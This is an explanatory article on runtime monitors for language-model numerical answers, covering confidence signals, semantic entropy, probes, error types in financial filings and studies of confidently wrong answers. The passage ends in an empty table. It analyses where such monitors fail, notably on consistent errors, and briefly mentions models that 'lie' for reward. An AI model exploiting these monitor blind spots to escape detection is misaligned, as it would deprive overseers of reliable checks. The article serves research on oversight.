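# Runtime monitoring and calculation errors in language models

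## What runtime monitors measure and how a number can be wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions about documents. Many of the answers are numbers, such as a company's total costs, a growth rate, or the average of a column, and some of them are wrong. A runtime monitor is a program that scores or flags a model's answer during use, without knowing the correct answer. A benchmark grader, by contrast, compares the model's answer with one worked out beforehand.

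Runtime monitoring is older than language models. In runtime verification, engineers attach a monitor to a running system and check its behaviour against a formal specification. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) presents this as a complement to proving a system correct in advance. A question about a company's accounts also has a specification, in a sense, because the number must follow from the filing. But writing that specification for a new question is most of the work of answering it. Many monitors for language models therefore use a substitute signal that tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

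Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, put this arrangement into a compact form. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Nobody has $y$ at run time. What the monitor has is a signal $s_t$ after each step $t$ of the answer, and a threshold $\lambda$. It raises an alarm at the first step where the signal drops below the threshold:

$$\Phi_t = 1 \text{ if } s_k < \lambda \text{ for some } k \le t, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

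An alarm can halt the answer, trigger a stronger check or bring in a human reviewer. The monitor can flag a correct answer (a false alarm) or fail to flag a wrong one (a missed detection). Raising $\lambda$ reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Choosing $\lambda$ well requires labelled answers from a calibration set that resembles the questions the monitor will later be used on. If the signal is so poor that wrong answers score as high as right ones, no choice of $\lambda$ can separate them.

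### From tokens to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes $P(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$, the probability of each token in its vocabulary given the question $x$ and everything it has written so far. Software around the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the answer should be the same on every run. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the answer can vary, and a setting called the temperature controls how much.

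A language model generates the digits of a sum the same way it generates the words around them and any intermediate steps before the answer, without a calculator unless someone has connected one. Suppose it writes the answer 62,151 as the three tokens "62", "," and "151", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.80. The probability of the whole number is their product, about 0.71. Programs usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called token log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. Here they are −0.11, −0.01 and −0.22.

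### What a monitor can read

Token log-probabilities require the least extra computation of any signal, because the model already produces them. The monitor still has to reduce them to one score. An average over a long answer hides one low-probability digit among a hundred high-probability words, while a minimum picks it out. In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of wrong answers to financial questions, Wang (2026) computed the average over the whole answer, as well as the average and the minimum over the final number alone. Galileo's commercial *Uncertainty* score derives an uncertainty for each token from the log-probabilities and uses the highest value in the response. If the response is just the number above, the token "151" sets the score, but in a full sentence, a near-even choice between "were" and "came to" might set it instead.

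A monitor can also have the model answer the question again. Wang took the greedy answer as the one a user would receive, sampled eight more at a temperature of 0.7, and measured confidence as the share of the eight that matched it. An answer counted as confident only if all eight matched. Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but measures how widely they are spread over different meanings. Repetition takes a lot of computation (eight extra answers per question here), and it misses consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives every time.

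P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. It comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, who had models propose an answer and then evaluate it. In Wang's version the model receives the question, the source text and its own answer in a new prompt, and the score is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}},$$

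where the two terms are the probabilities of "True" and "False" (in any capitalisation) as the first token of the reply. This costs one more pass through the model.

The signals described so far are all output-level signals, which are confidence scores computed from the model's output probabilities or its repeated answers. Ferrando assumes that a monitor gets little else, because the full reasoning state of a language model is inaccessible. This is roughly true for customers who use a model over the internet, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also record its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for each token. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, turns them into a score. Wang's probe averages the activations at one layer over all tokens of the answer, which gives a vector of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, and computes a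 weighted sum of them. Running the probe takes very little computation, but fitting the weights requires answers that someone has already graded.

A monitor can also use the steps the model wrote down and the document it was working from to check the calculation itself. For mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues took their signal from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Other monitors recompute the number with a program, or pass the figures and the formula to a symbolic solver. How much these checks can catch depends on how the number is wrong.

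### The kinds of numerical error

The example from here on is a question about Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal year 2025. It comes from *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a system for checking financial claims with a symbolic solver. Apple's income statement lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, which add up to $62,151 million. The original statement also gives this total, but Hall and colleagues blanked it out so that a model has to add the two items. They left the totals for 2024 and 2023 in the neighbouring columns.

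| Answer (millions of dollars unless stated) | How it comes about | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 62,151 | 34,550 + 27,601 | none |
| 61,151 | the carry from the hundreds column goes missing | arithmetic slip |
| 6,949 | 34,550 − 27,601 | wrong operation |
| 57,467 | the total for fiscal 2024 | binding error |
| 34,550 | selling, general and administrative costs left out | aggregation error |
| 283,111 | cost of goods sold (220,960) added in | aggregation error |
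| −62,151 | expenses entered as a negative amount | sign error |
| 62,151 thousand dollars | the heading "millions" overlooked | scale error |

An arithmetic slip applies the right operation to the right numbers but gets the wrong result. A wrong operation combines the right numbers using the wrong formula, though the arithmetic may be correct, as it is in 6,949. An aggregation error is a total, count or average that leaves out, repeats or wrongly includes items. Sign errors are more likely when the question asks for a change. For example, Apple's operating expenses rose by 4,684 million from 2024 to 2025, and subtracting in the wrong order turns the rise into a fall.

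In a binding error, the number exists in the source but belongs to a different entity, item, period, unit or scope than the answer claims. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on company filings, gives separate verdicts on the digits and on what they refer to. Its examples come from current models. GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of the games company Take-Two, but the filing gives that figure for one member firm, and the group held 2,854,645. Claude Opus 5.5 gave Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within one year (4,892) as its current debt (4,955). It also read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars, so 542 dollars became 0.54 million.

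That last case shows that the kinds of error overlap. A scale error on a copied number is a binding error of unit, and it has its own row in the table only because several studies count it separately. The answer 34,550 could also come from two different errors. The model may have started a sum and left out the second item, or it may have copied the research line as the total. Only the written steps can show which error occurred, and only if they reflect how the model produced the answer.

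Checking whether a number appears in the source is an unreliable test of calculated figures. On the blanked-out Apple table, the incorrect 57,467 and 34,550 both pass, and the correct 62,151 fails. The check does catch the errors 61,151, 6,949 and 283,111, but it would also reject any correctly calculated figure missing from the table.

Studies also classify errors differently, which matters when comparing their counts. Wang sorts errors mechanically, by whether the model's reasoning contains every number the calculation needs. If a number is missing, the error is one of "selection"; if all are present and the result is still wrong, it is one of "computation". Computation errors therefore include both the dropped carry and the mistaken subtraction. Zhu and colleagues would classify the subtraction as a binding error, since they count correct arithmetic with the wrong operation as a failure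 to refer to the right thing.

Whether an answer counts as wrong also depends on the grader's tolerance. Wang accepts an answer within 2% of the reference, and also accepts it after rescaling by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in either direction, because models and reference answers mix percentages with decimals and thousands with millions. This is a reasonable way to avoid marking answers wrong for harmless differences in format. But it would also accept the Apple answer with the dropped carry, which is off by 1.6%, the answer in thousands, and Claude's figure for Exxon Mobil, which is 1.3% too low. Hall and colleagues allow an error of only half a unit in the last reported place, here half a million dollars, so all seven wrong answers in the table would fail.

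### Measures of a monitor

Take ten answers, six correct and four wrong, and let a monitor rank them from most to least suspicious:

wrong, correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct, correct, wrong.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check only the top three answers, so the monitor flags those. Two of them are wrong, so precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 2/3. Recall, the share of all wrong answers that the monitor flagged, is 2/4. The third flagged answer is correct, so the false alarm rate, the share of all correct answers that the monitor flagged, is 1/6.

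Those figures change with the number of answers the reviewer checks. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four wrong and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answers rank above 6, 5, 3 and 0 correct ones, so 14 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 14/24, or 0.58. The last wrong answer lowers it most, and without that answer the AUROC would be 14/18, or 0.78. If that answer is Apple's 57,467, a confidence score will rank it last because the model gave it with high probability and repeated it eight times out of eight.

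Precision also falls as models improve, even if the monitor separates wrong from correct answers exactly as well as before. With the same recall of 1/2 and false alarm rate of 1/6, but only 40 wrong answers in 1,000, the monitor flags 20 wrong answers and 160 correct ones. Precision drops from 67% to 11%, while AUROC stays the same.

Checks that end in a verdict need different measures. A verifier in the style of Hall and colleagues accepts an answer, rejects it, or abstains when it cannot establish the facts or the formula. Suppose it accepts five of the ten answers above, four correct and one wrong, rejects three, two of them wrong, and abstains on the other two. The wrong answer it accepted is a false accept. Coverage is the share of answers on which it decides instead of abstaining, here 8/10. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 4/5, whereas a monitor's precision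 is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. A count of false accepts means little without coverage, since a verifier that abstains on everything never accepts a wrong answer.

### Three sets of financial questions

Much of the evidence on financial numbers comes from the same three benchmarks. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. Each question comes with a short program that computes the answer using operations such as "subtract" and "divide", so a grader can check the calculation as well as the result.

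*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions about tables and their surrounding paragraphs in 182 financial reports. The correct answer includes the scale (thousand, million, billion or percent), which often appears only in a heading or in the text.

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions about publicly traded companies, each with its supporting passage. The full set covers 40 companies and 361 filings, and 150 of the questions are openly available. Of the 8,908 questions sorted by type, 66% require numerical reasoning.

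## Why confidence and agreement need not track correctness

Suppose a model answers two questions about Apple's income statement, each time giving one answer a probability of 0.97 and spreading the remaining 0.03 over a few others. Its top answer to the first question, 62,151, is correct, but its top answer to the second is a figure from the wrong column. An output-level signal depends only on these probabilities or on answers sampled from them. Apart from sampling noise, it therefore has the same value for both questions, and any threshold that accepts one answer also accepts the other.

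In symbols, let $p$ be the model's distribution over possible answers to a question and $y^*$ the right answer. The signal is some function $s = f(p)$. Whether the favoured answer is right also depends on $y^*$, which is not an input to $f$. The most that any such function can deliver is a frequency,

$$\Pr(\text{favoured answer is right} \mid p),$$

the share of right answers among all the questions on which the model has that distribution. If the share is 90%, then 0.9 is the best possible score for every one of them, including the one in ten that is wrong. Within this group AUROC is 0.5.

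Confidence can still be useful across groups of answers. If a model's wrong answers tend to come with flatter probability distributions than its right ones, a flat distribution suggests that an answer may be wrong. But this signal misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

P(True), the probability a model gives that its answer is correct when asked in a second question, can also be high for a wrong answer. It comes from a different distribution than the answer did, but the same model produces both. A model that mistook the 2024 column for the 2025 column when answering can make the same mistake when grading.

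### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied it to meanings instead of wordings, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities within each group. Semantic entropy is then

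$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, \ln P(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $c$ runs over the groups. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can stand in for $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version performs about as well.

Take eight sampled answers to the Apple question. If all eight are 62,151, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. If five are 62,151 and three are 57,467, it is

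$$-\left(\tfrac{5}{8} \ln \tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} \ln \tfrac{3}{8}\right) \approx 0.66 \text{ nats}$$

If five of eight answers give the right total and three give the same wrong total, 57,467, the entropy of the answers is 0.66 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy is still 0.66 nats if the wrong total appears five times and the right one three times. Eight copies of 57,467 give an entropy of 0, the same as eight copies of the right total.

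Eight samples may miss a second meaning by chance. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) allows for this by treating the distribution over meanings as uncertain. With two possible meanings and a uniform prior, the basic version of its formula estimates the entropy at 0.28 nats for an 8–0 count, instead of 0. The full method reached the same AUROC as the original with only 59% of the samples. However, its estimate still depends only on the counts and the model's own probabilities, so eight wrong answers can score the same as eight right ones.

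Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked at trivia questions on which all of a model's sampled answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is 0 for every such question, so its AUROC on them is 0.5, even though nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. They trace the problem to the way a model produces probabilities. It first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities reflect only how likely an output is relative to the model's other outputs, not the overall size of the logits.

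Ma and colleagues built a score from the logits, which reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on the same questions. The logits therefore carry some information that the answer distribution does not, though not much by this measure, and a monitor needs access to the logits to use it.

### Grouping answers that differ by one digit

Semantic entropy also depends on the grouping step. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Either a small model trained for the purpose or a general language model can check for entailment.

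The judge can group answers wrongly by separating or merging them. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made a consistent answer look uncertain. In OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their research group at Oxford, it merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question called for only one of them. Merging is the worse mistake when monitoring numbers, because if "62,151" and "61,151" are grouped together, the entropy is 0 despite the disagreement.

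*Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether entailment models can tell such answers apart. The study tested 49 models on pairs of sentences built around numbers. One of the models was DeBERTa-v3, a later version of a small entailment model that Farquhar and colleagues had tried.

| What the pair tests | Example | Accuracy of DeBERTa-v3 |
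|---|---|---|
| Digits against words | "seventy six shirts" and "16 shirts" | 0.97 |
| Units | "285 kilograms" and "285 grams" | 0.89 |
| Arithmetic | 9 dimes and 7 more dimes; "16 dimes now" | 0.45 |

The first two rows are encouraging because grouping mostly means deciding whether two statements give the same quantity. But the only numbers spelled out in words were below 100 or round hundreds and thousands, so the test did not cover a pair like 62,151 and 61,151. The arithmetic score is close to worthless, because answering "entailment" to every pair would score 0.42. A small entailment model like this is therefore poor at judging whether a total follows from the figures in a filing.

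Some systems instead compare texts by their embeddings, vectors that a model assigns so that similar texts lie close together. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?" the candidates are an investor with a 20% stake and the same investor with 5%. An embedding model passes if the question's vector lies closer to the right candidate. Average accuracy across 13 models and 18 number formats was 0.54, and for four-digit integers it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The test compares each answer with the question rather than with the other answer, so it is only indirect evidence about grouping. Still, vectors with so little usable information about size are a weak basis for deciding whether two amounts are equal.

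When the answer is a single number, a program can avoid these problems by extracting the values and comparing them, but it then needs a tolerance. The 2% tolerance that Wang allowed for grading would again treat 62,151 and 61,151 as the same answer.

### Low probabilities in the wrong place

Token log-probabilities lose information in a different way. Take an answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The average log-probability is $\ln 0.99 = -0.0101$. Now let one token, a digit in the total, have a probability of only 0.4:

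$$\frac{199 \ln 0.99 + \ln 0.4}{200} = -0.0146.$$

The model gave that digit a probability below 0.5, but this barely changed the average log-probability. An answer with 200 tokens at a probability of 0.985 each, perhaps because its phrasing is slightly unusual, averages −0.0151 and so ranks as more suspicious than the answer with the unlikely digit.

Adding the log-probabilities instead of averaging them does not solve the problem, because the sum becomes more negative as the answer gets longer. The answer with the doubtful digit has a sum of −2.92, and so does an answer of about 290 tokens with no doubtful token. Semantic entropy has the same problem, since Farquhar and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of each sampled answer before adding up the probabilities in each group. They concede that averaging has little theoretical justification, and Ciosek and colleagues call it a heuristic.

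Taking the minimum over the final number avoids dilution, but it fails when the doubtful choice came earlier, because the later tokens are conditional on it. Suppose the model has written "34,550 +" and should now copy the selling, general and administrative costs, 27,601. It gives that figure a probability of 0.4, and gives 0.6 to the cost of goods sold, 220,960. Greedy decoding picks the larger. The next thing to write is the result, and 34,550 + 220,960 really is 255,510, so a model that adds well may give this number a probability of 0.97. The joint probability is a product,

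$$P(\text{operand}, \text{result} \mid x) = P(\text{operand} \mid x)\; P(\text{result} \mid \text{operand}, x) = 0.6 \times 0.97 \approx 0.58,$$

and a monitor that reads only the final number sees the 0.97. The better the model is at arithmetic, the closer this factor is to 1, whichever operand came before it. A wrong operation behaves in the same way: after "34,550 − 27,601 =", the most probable continuation is 6,949.

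Repeated sampling can help in this example because about three in eight samples would copy the right figure, but it would not help if the probability of the wrong figure were 0.99.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports results for Qwen3, an open-weight model that can answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning, using the same weights. In the version with 8 billion parameters, a high log-probability of the answer predicted that it was correct when the model answered directly, but that it was wrong when the model reasoned first. If the final answer merely follows from the reasoning already written, that would explain why log-probability becomes a weaker signal of correctness, but not why the relationship reverses.

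### What semantic entropy was meant to detect

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right mutation on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. Their definition excludes consistently wrong answers caused by errors in the training data, answers in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar said that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

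Within those limits, the method did well. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, including a dataset of elementary-school word problems, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers of all kinds averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy over wordings. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations are a main category of error.

It is less clear that the inference carries over to company filings. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because the models were too accurate with them for a study of confabulation. When a monitor checks financial answers, the model has the filing, so fewer errors should come from missing knowledge and more from misreading or miscalculating. These results do not show whether such errors vary across repeated answers to the same question.

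### A proof that agreement works

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that measures like semantic entropy track a model's error when a question has exactly one right answer. They have a similar result for ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. Whether these results contradict the argument so far depends on what "error" means.

Tomov and colleagues do not count answers as right or wrong. They measure how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and with a single right answer this distance reduces to

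$$EU = -\ln p(y^*),$$

where EU stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is 0 if the model gives the right answer all of the probability, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. To succeed, in their sense, is to put bounds on this quantity using the entropy $H(p)$ alone.

Their first theorem covers high entropy. If $H(p)$ is at least $\delta$, then EU is at least $-\ln \alpha_\delta$, where $\alpha_\delta$ is the largest probability any single answer can have at that entropy. With two possible answers and probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8, the larger probability is 0.625, so EU is at least 0.47. This bound always holds, whichever answer is right, so the theorem does not show that the favoured answer is wrong.

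For trusting a confident answer, the second theorem is the one that matters. Let $\gamma_\delta$ be the smallest probability that the favoured answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$, and let $\bar{L}$ be the average of EU over all questions. Then

$$\Pr\left(EU \le -\ln \gamma_\delta \mid H(p) \le \delta\right) \ge 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma_\delta)\,\Pr(H(p) \le \delta)}.$$

The event on the left means that the favoured answer is right. If $\gamma_\delta$ is 0.99, which corresponds to an entropy of at most 0.056, and 80% of answers are this confident, then an $\bar{L}$ of 0.2 implies that at least 95% of the confident answers are right.

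Suppose the model is confidently wrong on one question in ten, assigning the right answer a probability of 0.001. Those questions alone add $0.1 \times 6.9 = 0.69$ to $\bar{L}$. Even if EU is zero everywhere else, the guarantee drops to 81%. $\bar{L}$ already includes the confident errors, so the theorem guarantees that they are rare only if $\bar{L}$ is low. Estimating $\bar{L}$ requires questions with known answers. Because $\bar{L}$ is an average, it can be low even if the model is repeatedly confident and wrong on one kind of question, such as those whose scale appears only in a heading. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee for individual confident answers is possible.

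Most numerical questions fit the assumption of a single right answer. Apple's total operating expenses for a given year are one number, once the unit and rounding are fixed. Some questions are less precise, such as one about "debt" that does not specify a line of the balance sheet. Real ambiguity can make semantic entropy much less reliable. For the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the chance that semantic entropy correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.91 on trivia with one answer to 0.55 on questions with several.

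Low average loss is harder to take for granted. It depends on the model and the questions. Instruction tuning, the usual training to follow instructions, can make it less likely, and most people use instruction-tuned models. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of these models fell to zero on most of the ambiguous questions in their study. On the single-answer trivia, instruction tuning lowered the ranking score from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B, but raised it slightly for Llama 3.1 8B.

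Strong disagreement between the models in an ensemble implies high epistemic uncertainty, but agreement implies low uncertainty only if the models are accurate on average. In a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

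### Random slips and systematic errors

Whether repeated sampling exposes an error depends on how likely the model is to repeat it. Suppose a model garbles a digit in one attempt out of five, differently each time. If a user receives one of these slips, eight further samples will almost certainly contradict it. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability $q$, such as the total from the wrong column, the chance that all eight samples repeat it is $q^8$. That is under 2% for $q = 0.6$, 43% for $q = 0.9$, and 92% for $q = 0.99$. Drawing more samples helps expose errors with lower $q$, but it also makes the majority answer more likely to be the model's most probable one, whether or not it is correct. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer each time, so repetition cannot expose an error.

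Binding errors and wrong operations may well be systematic, because the misleading heading or ambiguous phrase that causes them is present on every run. Arithmetic slips can also be systematic if the network's method of addition fails on particular digits.

Althoubi measured how far wrong answers coincide. If $n$ of the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, and $n_a$ of those give the particular wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

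$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. Eight identical wrong answers give 1, eight different ones give 0, and a 5–3 split between two wrong answers gives 26/56, or 0.46. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, and switched only the reasoning on or off. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems it went from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger.

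Part of this rise could have come from a change in which problems the model got wrong, since reasoning also made it much more accurate. But the index still rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Reasoning therefore left fewer errors, but those that remained were more likely to repeat. The problems came from mathematics and science tests, not documents, so the size of the effect on financial questions is unknown.

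Consistency across different prompts was also an unreliable sign of correctness in one medical case study. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the agreement between runs on wrong answers a fixed preference can explain. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from some runs, simulated independent draws from them, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in held-out runs. The simulation reproduced nearly all of it for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, where the answers are numbers. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling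 procedure, so the gap may not be due to the model. Zhang and colleagues describe agreement as "graded evidence, not certification". It still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

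## Experiments on how well confidence signals detect wrong numbers

A confidence signal may still be good enough if models are rarely confident in a wrong number, but the argument so far does not show how often that happens. The simplest test is to compute the signal for every answer on a large benchmark and measure how well it ranks wrong answers above right ones.

Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, tested a confidence signal on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from 14 subjects. The model replied with an option, which takes one or two tokens, and the signal was the entropy of its next-token distribution. In their abstract, they report an AUROC of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics, and conclude that entropy stops predicting errors in subjects that depend on reasoning. But both figures come from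 only one of their four models, Phi-4.

| Subject | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Physics | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| All subjects | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Entropy's score for predicting errors is 0.10 to 0.18 lower in mathematics than in biology for every model. But entropy predicts Qwen 72B's errors in mathematics as well as it predicts Phi-4's errors in biology. Law, which involves little calculation, scores below mathematics for three of the four models. The size and family of the model therefore matter at least as much as the subject. The questions are also quite different from financial ones, because a model that picks from ten printed options cannot give a wrong number that is not on the list.

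### Errors that a model repeats fifteen times

An AUROC over all answers combines errors that vary from run to run with errors that do not. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the greedy answer, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and used an entailment model to compare their meanings. They classed a wrong greedy answer as a consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

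The questions were about trivia and school science, so most of these errors are factual errors, not calculation errors. For example, one model answered aluminium every time it was asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, which is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on blogs, which may have been in the training data.

They then built two test sets for each model and dataset, one in which all the wrong answers were consistent errors and one in which they were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, so a trained probe had the same amount of data in both cases. The table gives averages over the two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

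| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The fall of semantic entropy to about chance is the most striking result here, but it mostly follows from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. Suppose every consistent error has an entropy of 0, and so does a share $z$ of the right answers. A tie counts as half in AUROC, and a right answer with any spread at all ranks as more suspicious than the error. The AUROC is then $z/2$, which can never exceed 0.5. It would be 0.46 if 92% of the right answers were unanimous. (Semantic entropy used its own ten samples, so a few of the errors did show some spread, and the individual results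 range from 0.36 to 0.54.)

The other rows are more informative, because the selection did not use log-probabilities, P(True) or activations. All of these signals did worse on consistent errors. The score for average log-probability fell by 0.19 and the score for P(True) by 0.12, which suggests that errors a model repeats also tend to look confident by other measures. The probe's score fell by 0.10 but remained well above chance. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its average score on consistent errors was 0.75 instead of 0.81.

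Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors was consistent, and repeated sampling would miss those. On the trivia questions, inconsistent errors fell from 23,560 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 8,165 for one with 70 billion, while consistent errors rose from 1,124 to 3,819. The consistent share of all errors therefore rose from 5% to 32%, although the 8-billion Llama model made more consistent errors than the 70-billion one. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 7% at 3 billion parameters to 29% at 72 billion.

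The last row of the table is Tan and colleagues' proposed remedy, a cross-model probe. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}.$$

Adding a probe on a second model may help because different models tend to make different errors. Qwen2.5-7B made 952 consistent science errors. The larger Qwen2.5-14B repeated 29% of them just as consistently, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a probe on Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC on these errors from 0.83 to 0.88, while adding one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.85. Some of the gain from the larger Llama may come from its greater factual knowledge. That would help less with a company filing, where both models are given the same table and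 ambiguous heading.

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs below 0.55 for several detection methods on long chains of reasoning about internet standards. The researchers kept only examples on which repeated answers agreed closely, so the figure does not show how well the methods detect errors in general.

### Confident errors on company filings

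Wang tested whether the same problem arises with numbers from financial documents. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each received an excerpt from a filing, worked through the question in writing, and ended with a number. About 6,100 questions came from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA. The table divides the FinQA answers by whether they were right and whether all eight resampled answers matched them.

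| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |

These cells show the most errors a disagreement alarm can catch. The most sensitive alarm goes off whenever at least one of the eight samples differs from the answer, and an alarm that requires more disagreement can't catch any additional errors. The most sensitive alarm catches all the errors in the last column and none in the "confident, wrong" column. This amounts to 11 of every 30 errors (37%) for Qwen3-8B, 18 of 32 (56%) for Gemma-2-9B, and 35 of 40 (88%) for Llama-3.1-8B.

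Llama's high figure comes with an alarm on 65% of its answers, and almost half of those alarms would be false. For Qwen3-8B, the alarm would go off on only 17% of answers, and about two thirds of those answers would be wrong. Qwen3-8B is the most accurate of the three models, but most of its errors are ones it repeats. On TAT-QA, all three models were more accurate, and only 4% to 7% of answers were confident and wrong.

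Wang's sampling excluded unlikely tokens, and looser sampling might have produced some disagreement where the answers were unanimous. Wang also estimates that the grader mislabeled 4% to 6% of answers, about equally in both directions, so perhaps 2% to 3% of answers are right but were marked wrong. Even if all of those were among Qwen3-8B's confident errors, the 19% would only fall to about 16%.

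Over all FinQA answers, the best token log-probability score reached an AUROC of 0.605 to 0.705, depending on the model, and P(True) reached 0.657 to 0.703. Agreement among the eight samples varied more, from 0.651 for Qwen3-8B to 0.820 for Llama-3.1-8B. The linear probe reached 0.764 to 0.786. Agreement can't separate right from wrong among the confident answers, because by definition they all have the same agreement score. The other signals performed as follows on those answers.

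| AUROC among confident FinQA answers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
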